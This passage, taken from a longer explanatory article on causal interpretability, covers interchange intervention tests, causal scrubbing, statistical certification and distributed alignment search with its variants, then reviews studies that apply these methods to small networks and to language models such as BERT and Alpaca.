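The conclusion no longer follows with several variables. In a comparison of such tests on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Erik Jenner and his co-authors explain that IIA compares only the outputs, whereas causal abstraction requires the intermediate variables to match too. In the extreme case of a network that gives the same output for every input, any algorithm with that constant output scores 100 percent, whatever its steps. Muratore and Mathis likewise observe that IIA uses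 only an algorithm's answers, not its variables or rules. Two different algorithms that give the same answers under the tested swaps therefore get the same score.

Swapping one variable at a time can also fail to detect a false description of a network. Jenner and his co-authors describe a network that computes its answer five times and outputs the majority. Replacing any one copy leaves the majority unchanged, so swapping one copy at a time cannot reveal what the copies contain. Their post gives a false description that assigns different computations to the five copies but passes every test that swaps only one of them. Swapping several copies together shows that the description is false.

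Even a test with many simultaneous swaps depends on assumptions that papers often leave unstated. *Position* (2026), a paper about causal claims in interpretability, lists several for activation patching, including that the measured output reflects the property of interest and that the swap does not activate dormant parallel circuits. A perfect IIA tests neither of these assumptions, but it does rule out any hypothesis that predicted a different output on one of the tested swaps.

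### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, presents a related test. It replaces an activation with one from a random input on which the corresponding variable has the same value, so the variable never takes a new value. Activations that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant can come from any input. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before. A small transformer that checks whether brackets balance kept 88 percent of its performance under one hypothesis and 72 percent after the researchers added a more detailed claim. The two-unit network would fail this test too, because for the input (1, 1), h₁ may keep its value while h₂ comes from (0, 1), which gives −0.26 again. According to Jenner and his co-authors, causal scrubbing accepts some hypotheses that IIA would reject. If a hypothesis treats all the information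 in every activation as important, there is nothing to replace and it passes automatically. Causal scrubbing also compares average performance, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. It is stricter in another way, because it treats each path through the network separately and can combine activations from more inputs than ordinary swaps can.

### How many swaps are enough

The two-unit network has only 16 pairs, so its score is exact. For networks that take images or text, researchers can test only a sample of the pairs, so IIA is an estimate. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides statistical guarantees for such estimates. The researcher first specifies how to sample inputs and swaps, and chooses a threshold such as 90 percent. The method certifies the high-level model once the results establish, with 95 percent confidence, that the true average agreement under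 this sampling procedure meets the threshold.

If the researcher fixes the number of swaps n in advance, a standard formula gives a margin of error of √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), where δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. At 95 percent confidence, a margin of five percentage points takes 738 swaps and a margin of one point takes 18,445. Researchers often watch results as they come in, and the formula fails if they stop as soon as the score looks good.

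Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which remain valid however often someone checks the results. The more efficient version works like a series of bets. For each possible rate of disagreement, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the rate is wrong. If the rate is right, the gambler has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20 units, so the method rules out a rate once the gambler betting against it reaches 20. For a 10 percent disagreement rate, each successful swap multiplies the gambler's money by 1.05 at the largest bet allowed, so about 62 successes in a row are enough to rule that rate out.

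The experiments used a network that classifies handwritten digits. The high-level models were reduced versions of the network, which kept 64, 128 or 256 of the 512 units in one layer, rather than algorithms in human concepts. Each test took two images and copied each retained unit's value from one run to the other with a fixed probability. When that probability was 10 percent, the best reduced version agreed with the network about 99 percent of the time. These are the numbers of swaps it needed:

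| Threshold | With betting | With the simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 64 | 1,141 |
| 95 percent | 252 | 6,888 |

When the probability rose to 50 percent, agreement for the same version fell to about 69 percent, and none of the twelve reduced versions reached the 90 percent threshold. A certificate therefore applies only to the kind of swap the researcher specified.

When a search covers many layers and reports the best score, the winning layer may have done well by luck. A guarantee designed for a single test does not account for this. The simplest correction Asiaee suggests is to divide the accepted chance of error by the number of candidates. With 20 layers, an accepted chance of 5 percent becomes 0.25 percent for each layer.

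Repeated swaps on the same inputs also provide less evidence than the same number of swaps on different inputs. In *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using*, none of the 384 swaps produced the predicted answer, but they came from only 16 pairs of inputs, each tested at 24 places in the model. The result is strong evidence about those pairs but much weaker evidence about new ones.

Asiaee's guarantees address sampling error but do not establish that the high-level model captures the network's causal structure. In the two-unit network, for example, the proposed match for h₁ is wrong even though there is no sampling error.

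## Learning which subspace to swap

The neuron h₁ does not match V₁ because the two-unit network represents x₁ along a direction between its two neurons. In a network this small, researchers can work out the direction from the weights. This is impractical in language models, which have thousands of activations per layer, so researchers search for the direction automatically. The standard method is distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023 together with the two-unit example. DAS makes swaps, compares the results with the algorithm's predictions, and adjusts the directions to reduce the errors.

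### Swapping in rotated coordinates

Rotating the two-unit network's hidden state by −20 degrees gives the coordinates r₁ and r₂, which equal x₁ and x₂. A distributed interchange intervention swaps values in rotated coordinates like these. It rotates the base and source states, replaces the chosen coordinates of the base state with those of the source state, and then reverses the rotation.

For example, the base input (0, 1) gives the hidden state (−0.34, 0.94), and the source input (1, 0) gives (0.94, 0.34). Replacing the base's value of r₁ with the source's changes the base's hidden state to (0.60, 1.28), and the network outputs "true", as the algorithm predicts.

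The pair on which swapping h₁ failed, base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), gives the same hidden state and now succeeds. Swapping r₁ always produces the state the network would compute for an input with the source's x₁ and the base's x₂. The network answers all four inputs correctly, so all 16 swaps must agree with the algorithm.

When an algorithm has several variables, each gets its own block of rotated coordinates and can have its own source input:

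h_new = R⁻¹[Proj₀(R h_b) + Σⱼ Projⱼ(R h_sⱼ)]

- R is the rotation and R⁻¹ reverses it.
- h_b is the state on the base input, and h_sⱼ is the state on the source input for variable j.
- Projⱼ keeps the coordinates that belong to variable j and sets the others to zero.
- Proj₀ does the same for the leftover coordinates, which keep their base values.

### Why a few directions are enough

A rotation of d activations is a matrix with d² numbers, but most of them have no effect on the swap. Suppose the variable occupies k rotated coordinates, and let P be the matrix whose columns are the k corresponding directions. The other coordinates go through the rotation and back without changing, whatever axes describe them. The swap then simplifies to:

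h_new = h_b + P Pᵀ(h_s − h_b)

Multiplying by Pᵀ gives the difference between the source and base states along each chosen direction. Multiplying by P converts those differences back into activations, which the formula adds to the base state.

In the example above, P is the single direction (0.94, 0.34), and h_s − h_b is (1.28, −0.60). The difference along P is 0.94 × 1.28 − 0.34 × 0.60 = 1.00. Adding 1.00 × (0.94, 0.34) to (−0.34, 0.94) gives (0.60, 1.28), the same state as before.

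Only P appears in the formula, so a program does not need to learn the rest of the rotation. For a two-dimensional subspace of 512 activations, P has 1,024 numbers, while the full matrix has 262,144. Mueller and colleagues therefore learn only the k directions.

The swap also depends on P only through P Pᵀ, which stays the same if the k directions are rotated within their subspace. When k is greater than one, DAS therefore identifies a subspace but no particular directions within it.

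### The training loop

DAS starts from random directions and improves them by gradient descent, the procedure used to train neural networks. It changes only P and keeps the network's weights frozen.

1. Choose a base input, a source input and a variable. Make the swap in the algorithm and record its output as the label.
2. Run the network on both inputs and swap their states along the current P.
3. Compute the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network now gives to the label.
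4. Calculate how a small change in P would change the loss, and move P in the direction that lowers it.
5. Repeat over many pairs, then measure interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on new pairs.

In the notation used for IIA, DAS looks for the P that minimizes

Σ CE(N_P←s(b), H_X←s(b))

where CE is the cross-entropy between the network's output and the algorithm's output under the matching swap. IIA itself would not work as a training signal. A slight turn of P usually changes none of the network's answers, so IIA gives no hint about which way to turn.

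The two-unit network shows the difference if we treat its final sum as the log-odds of "true". With base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), the label is "true". A swap along the h₁ axis gives "true" a probability of about 43 percent and a loss of 0.83. A swap along the 20-degree direction raises the probability to 52 percent and lowers the loss to 0.65. The loss falls steadily as the direction turns from 0 to 20 degrees, although the answer changes only at about 14 degrees. Every direction between about 14 and 23 degrees gets all 16 swaps right, so a perfect IIA does not determine the exact direction.

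The columns of P must have length one and stay at right angles to each other, or the swap would stretch the copied values. Geiger and colleagues ensure this with a built-in function of the software library PyTorch. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) instead trains an unconstrained matrix and, before each swap, extracts perpendicular directions from it using a standard technique called QR decomposition.

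Gradient descent can get stuck at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so Geiger and colleagues ran each experiment from three random starting points and reported the best result. For the task with two pairs of objects, they trained on 640,000 examples and tested on 19,200. Training took less than ten minutes on one graphics processor.

Searching every group of neurons would take far longer than DAS. Geiger and colleagues estimated that testing every group of 16 neurons in a layer of 32 would take about 600 million seconds, or nearly two decades. They estimated 2 × 10⁵⁸ seconds for groups of 32 among the 768 activations at one position in BERT. DAS took 502 and 1,105 seconds on the two tasks. Unlike the exhaustive search, it can also find directions that don't align with individual neurons.

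Researchers can also apply DAS again inside a subspace they have found. Suppose a subspace appears to represent whether one word is more general than another. Researchers can hold the first rotation fixed and train a second one to look for the identity of each word within that subspace. If they find both identities, the network may be storing the two words there and comparing them later.

### What the researcher still chooses

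Researchers using DAS must choose an algorithm to test, a layer and token position to search, and a number of dimensions. Sutter and colleagues point out in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that which coordinates belong to which variable is also fixed before training begins.

Researchers often choose the number of dimensions by judgement. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, the variables are binary, so one direction is enough for each. Mueller and colleagues use 16 dimensions for the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question and for the carried one in addition problems. They use an eighth of the residual stream's dimensions for facts about cities and half for the letter of the right answer, reasoning that token representations take up more dimensions.

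The residual stream of Gemma-2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so learning a subspace with half that many dimensions means learning about 2.7 million numbers. Mueller and colleagues trained them on roughly 300 examples of a simple question task. With so many more numbers than examples, a good fit to the training pairs is weak evidence that the subspace encodes the variable, so the result has to be judged on pairs that DAS has not seen.

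Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights to test whether it can produce a match where none exists. These networks performed at chance on the task with two pairs of objects. IIA also stayed at chance when the hidden layer was small, but it rose when the layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16 input numbers. A large enough random network has so many directions that some change the output in the desired way.

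The choice of pairs also matters, because DAS may learn a different variable that gives the same labels. If the base is 27 + 64 = 91 and the source is 21 + 60 = 81, only the base has a carry from the ones column, so swapping the carry should change the answer to 81. But copying the tens digit of the source's answer would also give 81. Using 42 + 29 = 71 as the source distinguishes the two variables. Both sums then have a carry, so swapping it should leave the answer at 91, while copying the tens digit would give 71.

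Mueller and colleagues encountered this problem in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. When they used pairs that differed only in the carry, DAS appeared to find the carry in the middle layers at the last token. With random pairs, the swaps failed completely, and the researchers concluded that DAS had probably found the tens digit instead.

### The cost of searching many sites

A researcher who does not know the right layer has to train DAS at each candidate layer. In *PLOT*, Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) searched the last token's activations across all 26 layers of Gemma-2 2B for two variables in the multiple-choice task. The search took about 510 minutes.

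Their alternative narrows the search before any training. It copies the whole state at each layer in turn and records how the output changes over many pairs of inputs. It does the same for each variable in the algorithm. It then finds the layers whose effects best resemble each variable's by using optimal transport, a mathematical method for pairing two collections so that the total difference between paired items is as small as possible. Finally, it uses separate pairs of inputs to choose among the leading layers, and runs DAS only on the chosen ones.

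This cut the time to about 25 minutes, while average IIA fell from 89.6 to 87.5 percent. Almost all of the drop was on the position of the right answer. The method adds little freedom to overfit because the swap still uses a linear subspace. But copying a whole layer changes every variable stored there, so the first stage could overlook a layer where other variables mask the effect of the one under study.

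Another way to avoid choosing a token position is to treat the activations at all positions as a single long vector. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) does this for short sums in GPT-2 small and reports similar results with 64, 128 and 256 dimensions. Learning only the directions to be swapped makes this practical for short inputs. But the subspace can mix information from several positions, so it no longer shows where the variable is.

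### Learning the number of dimensions

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the subspace sizes together with the rotation, so researchers don't have to choose k. With ordinary DAS, a complete search over a 1,024-dimensional state would need a separate run for every size from 1 to 1,024.

It lines up the rotated coordinates in order and places movable boundaries between the blocks for different variables. A boundary that jumped from one whole number to the next would give gradient descent nothing to follow, so the edges are soft. Coordinate i belongs to variable j with the weight

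mⱼ(i) = σ((i − bⱼ)/β) × σ((bⱼ₊₁ − i)/β)

where bⱼ and bⱼ₊₁ are the block's boundaries, β is a temperature, and σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. During training, each coordinate becomes a mixture of its source value, with weight m, and its base value, with weight 1 − m.

Suppose a block runs from 100 to 200. At β = 10, coordinate 190 has a weight of 0.73 and coordinate 210 a weight of 0.27, so the swap copies part of each. At β = 1, the weights are almost exactly 1 and 0. Wu and colleagues gradually lower β during training (annealing) and round every weight to 0 or 1 for the final test, so that each coordinate is either swapped completely or left unchanged.

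Boundless DAS has to learn the full rotation because a boundary may end up anywhere. For Alpaca, a language model with 4,096 activations at each token position in a layer, this requires learning 16.8 million numbers. Wu and colleagues still had to choose which layers and token positions to search, and they trained the method at seven layers and a range of positions. They also made the blocks for different variables equal in size.

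The subspace can also grow during training, and the loss that Wu and colleagues define has no penalty for its size. As the subspace approaches the whole state, the swap becomes more like whole-state patching, which gives little evidence of a separate variable. For comparison, Wu and colleagues also measured IIA with a random rotation in place of the learned one.

A large subspace may also fail. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for the carry in two versions of a model that adds four-digit numbers. The learned subspace took up just over half of the dimensions in both versions, but on new problems the swaps produced the predicted answer only 1.6 percent of the time in one and 12.5 percent in the other.

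*Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (2026) learns which variable to assign each rotated dimension to, where the variables are positions in a sequence of speech sounds. This gives each variable its own block of dimensions without fixing the block sizes beforehand, but the search must also fit the assignment.

### Changing one variable and leaving others alone

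Ordinary DAS can learn a subspace that carries more than the intended variable, especially if every training pair calls for a changed answer. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) addressed this with multi-task DAS in *RAVEL*. RAVEL is a benchmark that uses facts about cities, Nobel laureates and other kinds of entity to test whether a method can separate one attribute from the rest.

Suppose the base text is about Paris, the source text is about Tokyo, and the target is the continent. After the swap, "Paris is in the continent of" should lead to "Asia", but "People in Paris speak" should still lead to "French". Multi-task DAS trains on both requirements, so copying everything about Tokyo no longer gives a low loss.

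Unlike the other variants, this one reduces the freedom to overfit, but it requires the researcher to list the attributes that should stay the same. It does not protect against changes to attributes outside that list. A perfect score may be impossible because the network may not store two attributes separately.

### A second network that chooses the site

With multi-task DAS, the researcher still has to choose a token, usually the last one in the entity's name. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) replaced this choice with a hypernetwork, a second neural network whose output sets up the swap in the network under study.

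The hypernetwork is a transformer that receives a description in words, such as "the country of a city", and the other network's activations on the base and source texts. If the base is "Vienna is in" and the source is "I love Paris", the hypernetwork may pair "nna", the last token of "Vienna", with "Paris". Copying the country subspace from "Paris" to "nna" should then make the other network continue the base with "France".

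The hypernetwork also adjusts the subspace to the description and the two texts. It starts from a shared set of perpendicular directions and produces a vector v, which defines a Householder transformation:

H = I − 2vvᵀ/(vᵀv)

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. H reflects every direction across the hyperplane perpendicular to v. Reflection preserves lengths and angles, so the directions remain perpendicular to each other. The hypernetwork can therefore move the whole subspace by producing a single vector, v.

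Sun and colleagues still choose the layer and the number of dimensions. They tried from 32 to 2,048 dimensions and settled on 128 out of 4,096. Training HyperDAS on one attribute for an epoch takes about 2.4 times as much computation as multi-task DAS. For all 23 attributes in RAVEL, however, HyperDAS needs about 68 gigabytes of memory, compared with 110 for multi-task DAS, because it uses the same hypernetwork for every attribute.

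The extra power gives the hypernetwork new ways to score well without finding the variable. It could detect which attribute the base prompt is about, then make an effective swap when that attribute is the target and do nothing otherwise. This would satisfy both of RAVEL's requirements without a subspace specific to the attribute. Sun and colleagues prevent this by hiding the relevant part of the base prompt from the hypernetwork.

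HyperDAS begins with weighted combinations of tokens so that the choice of tokens can be trained, much as Boundless DAS begins with soft boundaries, but these mixtures allow another shortcut. HyperDAS learned to copy the entity's last token into many positions when there was no penalty, and to blend many states into an artificial one when the penalty was too strong. Both versions scored about 94 percent on one kind of entity while mixtures were allowed, but failed when the test required pairs of single tokens. Sun and colleagues adjusted the penalty until the learned pairs also passed this stricter test.

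Even the successful version sometimes read from one token and wrote to another. For three-token city names, it took information from the last token in at least 95 percent of source texts but inserted it at the second-last token of the base. If a token holds the variable, one would expect to read and write it in the same place. Sun and colleagues therefore tested a symmetric version, which treats base and source texts alike. It averaged 76.9 percent, against 84.7 percent for the successful version and 76.0 percent for multi-task DAS. Most of the drop came from verbs, and the symmetric version did slightly better on cities, so the successful version's advantage does not come simply from reading and writing in different places.

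### Doing without a full algorithm

All of these methods get their labels by running an algorithm, but training only uses the algorithm's outputs. Muratore and Mathis therefore ask the researcher only for a list of the possible answers to each prompt and a rule for what a swap should do to them. When the variable is the position of the right answer, the list is the four option labels in order, and the rule is that the base should take on the source's position.

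The training target comes from the probabilities that the frozen network gives to the listed answers. Since this requires no prepared labels, the method can pair prompts at random. In one test on Gemma-2 2B, random pairs drawn from 383 prompts gave an IIA of 90.8 percent, close to the 91.4 percent from prepared pairs with algorithmic labels. Muratore and Mathis attribute this result mainly to the larger supply of source prompts. With the same data and amount of training, their method and DAS performed about equally well.

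How much work the method saves depends on the variable. For example, one has to solve an addition problem before listing its two possible sums, with and without a carry. The targets are also only as informative as the network's own probabilities. The method did worse than DAS on RAVEL, where the model spreads its probability over many answers.

### Replacing the rotation

Geiger and colleagues noted in 2023 that the map into new coordinates could be nonlinear, provided it was invertible and suitable for gradient descent, but they expected nonlinear maps to be harder to train. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) presents DAS in this general form, with a learnable invertible function in place of the rotation.

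Lea Hirlimann and colleagues submitted two nonlinear extensions of DAS to a 2025 competition based on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark. One applies tanh, a function that squeezes numbers to between −1 and 1. The other also adds a small neural network used only during training. The organizers, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that both raised average IIA across layers from 58 to 70 percent for the variable representing a city's country in Llama 3.1 8B.

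A nonlinear map could handle onion representations, which no rotation can separate, but it may also compute the variable itself, as the translation of the shortcut circuit does. The extra network improved little or not at all on tanh alone for most of the variables where both were tested. Arad and colleagues call for further controls to show that the variable was already in the model.

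## Algorithms found in networks trained for one task

Geiger and colleagues first tried distributed alignment search (DAS) in 2023 on two networks that had each learned a single task perfectly. For tasks this simple, a researcher can write down several complete algorithms in advance and compare how well each describes the network.

### Two pairs of objects

One task, hierarchical equality, uses two pairs of objects and is written as (w = x) = (y = z). In the smaller version of the network, each object was a random vector of four numbers, and each of the three hidden layers had 16 units. The network answered correctly even for objects that had not appeared in training, so it was not relying on having memorized particular objects.

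Geiger and colleagues compared three algorithms:

- "Both equalities" compares w with x and y with z, then compares the two results.
- "Left equality" compares w with x and leaves everything else to the last step.
- "First object" only stores w and leaves all the comparing to the last step.

All three give the right answer on every input, so the network's ordinary behaviour cannot distinguish them, but interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) can. The table shows IIA in percent for DAS with eight dimensions per variable, and for two ways of matching variables to neurons in layer 1. Chance is 50 percent.

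| Algorithm | DAS, layer 1 | DAS, layer 2 | DAS, layer 3 | Neuron search | Nearest neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 100 | 57 | 50 | 60 | 73 |
| Left equality | 90 | 56 | 50 | 64 | 60 |
| First object | 52 | 53 | 51 | 50 | 46 |

The algorithm with both equalities fits best, but only at layer 1. By layer 3 the network has probably combined the two comparisons into an answer, so there would be no separate comparison to swap. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* reports the same drop in fit for linear maps in a rerun of the experiment.

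The 90 percent for left equality is surprisingly low. If DAS can swap both equalities almost without error, the subspace it found for w = x should also score close to 100 percent when tested alone. Gradient descent apparently did not find that subspace when training on left equality alone. DAS can therefore give a low score even when a good subspace exists.

The neuron search was also incomplete because it tried only groups of neighbouring neurons, although the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. The "nearest neurons" method, which replaced each learned direction with a neuron close to it, scored 73 percent for both equalities, while the search scored 60 percent. The search had therefore missed better groups.

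These scores come from the pairs that DAS trained on, and each DAS score is the best of three runs. Overfitting is unlikely because this network's rotation has only 256 numbers, far fewer than the number of training examples. In 2026, Chang and colleagues removed most of the remaining doubt by repeating the experiment with ten random seeds and testing on new pairs, where DAS averaged 99.7 percent.

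The rerun also gave different results for neurons. Chang and colleagues selected up to 16 of the network's 48 hidden neurons for each variable, and their swaps averaged 99.3 percent without any rotation. These swaps were more flexible than the ones from 2023, which copied each neuron's source value. The new method multiplies the difference between source and base by an adjustable strength and adds the result to the base value. If a neuron has the value 2 on the base and 5 on the source, a strength of 2 moves it to 8, which may be a value the network never computes.

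In 2025, Geiger and colleagues argued that this network implements the algorithm only after a change of coordinates, partly because attempts to match variables with groups of neurons had failed. The rerun weakens that argument on the hierarchical equality task, but methods using neurons did much worse on another task. Chang and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which reads its input step by step and updates a stored state, to add two four-digit binary numbers. For the three internal carries, DAS averaged 99.1 percent, while the best method using neurons averaged 79.2 percent.

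### Sentences with negation

The other network in the 2023 experiments was a version of BERT trained on pairs of sentences that differ by one word, which Geiger and colleagues built for their 2020 study. In 1,202 of the 2,678 pairs, the word "not" reverses the direction of the inference. For example, "The children are holding flowers" implies "The children are holding plants", but "The children are not holding plants" implies "The children are not holding flowers".

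A short algorithm solves the task with two variables. One records whether the first word implies the second, as "flowers" implies "plants", and the other records whether the sentences contain "not". The answer is the first variable, reversed if there is a negation.

In 2020, Geiger and colleagues swapped whole vectors at one location in BERT, using every pair of examples, about seven million swaps. The largest set they found in which every swap agreed with the algorithm had only 98 examples. In 2023, they got much better results by using DAS to search the activations of a special token at the start of the input, from which BERT computes its final answer. With 256 of the 768 dimensions for each variable, IIA was 100 percent at layer 9, compared with 67 percent at layer 7 and 86 percent at layer 11. When they searched only for the relation between the words, 64 dimensions were enough for 100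 percent at layer 9.

Matching the variables to the nearest neurons gave scores around chance. The published scores for the wider neuron search match those for hierarchical equality in all nine places, probably because of a copying error, so they aren't useful for comparison.

Overfitting is a greater concern here because the rotation has about 590,000 numbers and DAS trained it on at most 24,000 examples. The table of results again gives the best of three runs on training pairs, but the paper's appendix also plots IIA on unseen examples.

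### Whether a subspace splits into simpler parts

A perfect score, even on new pairs, does not establish what a subspace contains. Suppose a researcher copies the objects w and x from the source at the input layer of the hierarchical equality network. The first pair now matches exactly when the source's first pair does, so the swap scores 100 percent for left equality. But the copied part contains the two objects, which the network has not yet compared.

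Geiger and colleagues therefore applied DAS again inside each subspace and looked in half of its dimensions for one of the items being compared.

For example, suppose the base is (A, B, C, C), whose answer is "no", and the source's first two objects are B and D. If the subspace stores both objects, swapping the part for w changes the base's first pair to (B, B). The objects in each pair then match, so the answer should change to "yes". If the subspace stores only the fact that the pair is different, swapping any part of it cannot reliably produce this change, because it does not store whether the source's first object equals the base's second.

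For hierarchical equality, the second stage scored at chance, 50 or 51 percent. Geiger and colleagues concluded that the network represents the relation and not the objects. The small size of the subspace supports this. A single direction per variable already gave 88 percent for both equalities, although two objects take eight numbers to describe. However, the test can only find objects that are stored along directions.

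The second stage scored 97 or 98 percent on BERT. According to the paper, the apparent variable for the relation between two words was a data structure containing both words. Swapping the whole structure changes the relation, just as copying both objects at the input does in the hierarchical equality network. There was already some evidence for this in the first stage, where an algorithm that stores only the identity of one word scored between 88 and 96 percent on BERT, while its counterpart for hierarchical equality stayed near chance.

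Because of how the source words were chosen, the swaps in BERT may have copied the relation between the source's two words rather than a single word. Geiger and colleagues chose source words that were either more general or more specific than the word they would be compared with, so that every swap had a clear right answer. A word such as "instrument" is usually the more general one in any pair, so copying the relation would often produce the same answer as copying the word. Words in the middle of the scale can distinguish the two explanations. "Dog", for example, is more general than "poodle" but more specific than "animal", so its relation depends on its partner. A high score is strong evidence that BERT stores the words only if the test includes enough cases like this.

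### Objects first, relation later

A network can also store the items at one depth and their relation at another. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) studied a visual version of hierarchical equality in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Each object had one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colours. The researchers took models pretrained on large image collections and trained them further on the task. The best ones answered at least 97 percent of new images correctly.

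DAS found separate subspaces for shape and colour in the early layers of CLIP, a model first trained to match images with captions. A swap could change an object's colour without changing its shape. From layer 5 onwards, the same kind of swap did no better than chance.

The relation appeared at about the same depth. Lepori and colleagues trained a probe to tell matching pairs from mismatching ones and added its "different" direction to the activations of a matching pair. At layer 5 this reliably made the model treat the pair as different, whatever the objects looked like. Adding the direction for the pair's actual relation had little effect. In deeper layers the probe stayed accurate but the intervention mostly failed, so the information was still present but no longer affected the answer in the same way.

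The comparison was only partly abstract. The model could still compare objects when the researchers replaced the representations of the objects' colours or shapes with sums of familiar ones, but not with random vectors.

### Different algorithms for the same counting task

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained several kinds of network on one counting task. The network receives up to 20 tokens and then a signal, and must then produce the same number of response tokens and stop. One possible program keeps a single count that goes up for each token shown and down for each response, and stops at zero. Another counts the tokens shown and the responses separately, and stops when the two counts are equal.

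With DAS, the single-count program fitted recurrent networks better, provided the tokens shown were different from the response tokens. When the task used the same token for both, neither program fitted one common type of recurrent network well. Using the same token led that type of network to a different solution, although it makes almost no difference to a person doing the task.

Small transformers solved the task in yet another way. To test whether the models kept a running count, Grant and colleagues replaced the whole state at the latest token, after the first layer, with the state from another sequence. If that state stored the count, the model would continue with the other sequence's count. They concluded that transformers without built-in position information instead recompute the count from all the earlier tokens at every step.

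Even in the recurrent networks that fitted well, the count did not behave exactly like a variable in a computer program. Swaps failed more often when the numbers were large or the two counts were far apart. Single neurons were also misleading. In one network with 20-number state vectors, two neurons followed the count closely, but swapping both gave the predicted behaviour only 39.9 percent of the time.

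Grant and colleagues replaced the rotation with a more general linear map, which can also stretch and skew the axes, to describe the networks that DAS had failed to fit. IIA rose above 95 percent for both programs. The single count equals the difference between the two counts, so a linear map can convert between these descriptions. The swaps now controlled the networks well, but their scores no longer showed which program the networks were using.

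### A general method built on a shortcut

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, followed a transformer through its training on 17-line programs. A program might set k to 2, j to k and w to j, and the transformer then had to give the value of w. Each program also included assignments that were irrelevant to the question.

Accuracy rose in jumps, from 12 percent to 56 percent and then to over 99 percent. At the middle stage, the model often answered with the number on the first or second line, a shortcut that works for many programs. By the end, it could follow chains of up to four assignments.

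Wu and colleagues looked for separate subspaces for numbers and variable names, using only programs that the first-line shortcut could not solve. Swaps succeeded 92 percent of the time in a 10-dimensional subspace for numbers and 87 percent of the time in a 26-dimensional subspace for names. They chose these dimensions with classifiers instead of DAS, which searches for directions that make swaps succeed. The scores are therefore more convincing than equal scores from DAS would be.

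The shortcut remained. When the answer was on the first line, swapping the final token's state early in the network still changed the answer more than 80 percent of the time. An algorithm that always follows the chain therefore predicts the right answers for these programs but misdescribes how the model computes them.

### Several perfect descriptions of one network

In very small networks, researchers can check every possible match between variables and neurons. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR has many equivalent formulas. For example, "(A or B) and not (A and B)" is equivalent to "(A and not B) or (B and not A)".

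Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms on this network and found 159 matches with an IIA of 100 percent, including some for each algorithm. Some duplication is harmless, because when one layer passes a value on to the next, swapping it in either layer can work. Perfect scores for two different algorithms are a more serious problem, because the algorithms describe different steps between input and output.

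Méloux and colleagues also trained networks on various logic gates, with two to five units per hidden layer. Fewer than 2 percent of these networks had exactly one perfect match. The median number of matches rose from 8 in the smallest networks to about 3,700 in the largest. It fell when a network had to compute several gates at once, though the decline levelled off after four gates. Networks that perform more tasks may have less spare capacity for alternative descriptions, but the researchers could not run the same exhaustive search on large models.

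## Variables found in language models

A general language model isn't trained specifically for the task a researcher wants to explain, and no one can list all the algorithms it might use. In most studies, researchers therefore propose a few candidate algorithms and test which one best predicts the effects of interchange interventions.

### Checking a price against two bounds

Wu and colleagues introduced Boundless DAS in 2023 and used it on Alpaca, an instruction-following language model with 7 billion parameters. Each prompt told Alpaca to say yes only if a price was between two amounts, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and then gave the price. Alpaca answered 85 percent of the prompts correctly.

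The researchers compared four algorithms, all of which would solve the task perfectly:

- "Left boundary" stores whether the price is above the lower bound and checks the upper bound in the last step.
- "Left and right boundary" stores the results of both checks and answers yes if both are true.
- "Midpoint distance" stores the midpoint between the bounds and answers yes if the price is close enough to it.
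- "Bracket identity" stores the two bounds as one interval and leaves the comparing to the last step.

Suppose the base prompt asks whether a price of 2.00 is between 3.00 and 8.00, and the source prompt asks whether 5.00 is between 1.00 and 4.00. Both answers are no, because 2.00 is too low and 5.00 is too high. If Alpaca stores whether the price is above the lower bound, copying that result from the source should change the base's answer to yes, whereas copying a finished answer would leave it at no.

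| Algorithm | Best IIA (percent) | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | 90 | about 50 |
| Left and right boundary | 86 | about 50 |
| Midpoint distance | 70 | about 60 |
| Bracket identity | 72 | about 60 |

The two boundary algorithms' scores were at least as high as Alpaca's own accuracy. The algorithms are compatible, since the first leaves out one of the second's variables. In successful runs, each variable took up 5 to 10 percent of the dimensions.

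Wu and colleagues searched seven of the 32 layers, at every token from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt. The checks appeared most clearly at layer 10, just after the price. IIA dropped at the next four tokens and was high again at the final token in later layers. Alpaca therefore seems to make both checks soon after reading the price and copy the results to the final token before it answers.

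The evidence against the other two algorithms is weaker than the evidence for these. The search began after the tokens that state the bounds, so it skipped the tokens that contain the interval. The low score for bracket identity therefore shows only that Boundless DAS found no separate copy of the interval at later tokens. Wu and colleagues also warn that a failed search does not prove a variable is absent, because the network may store it in a nonlinear form.

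IIA for the two-check algorithm still reached 71 percent on 1,000 prompts that Alpaca got wrong. This suggests that Alpaca often makes the same comparisons even when its final answer is wrong.

### Comparing quantities in different units

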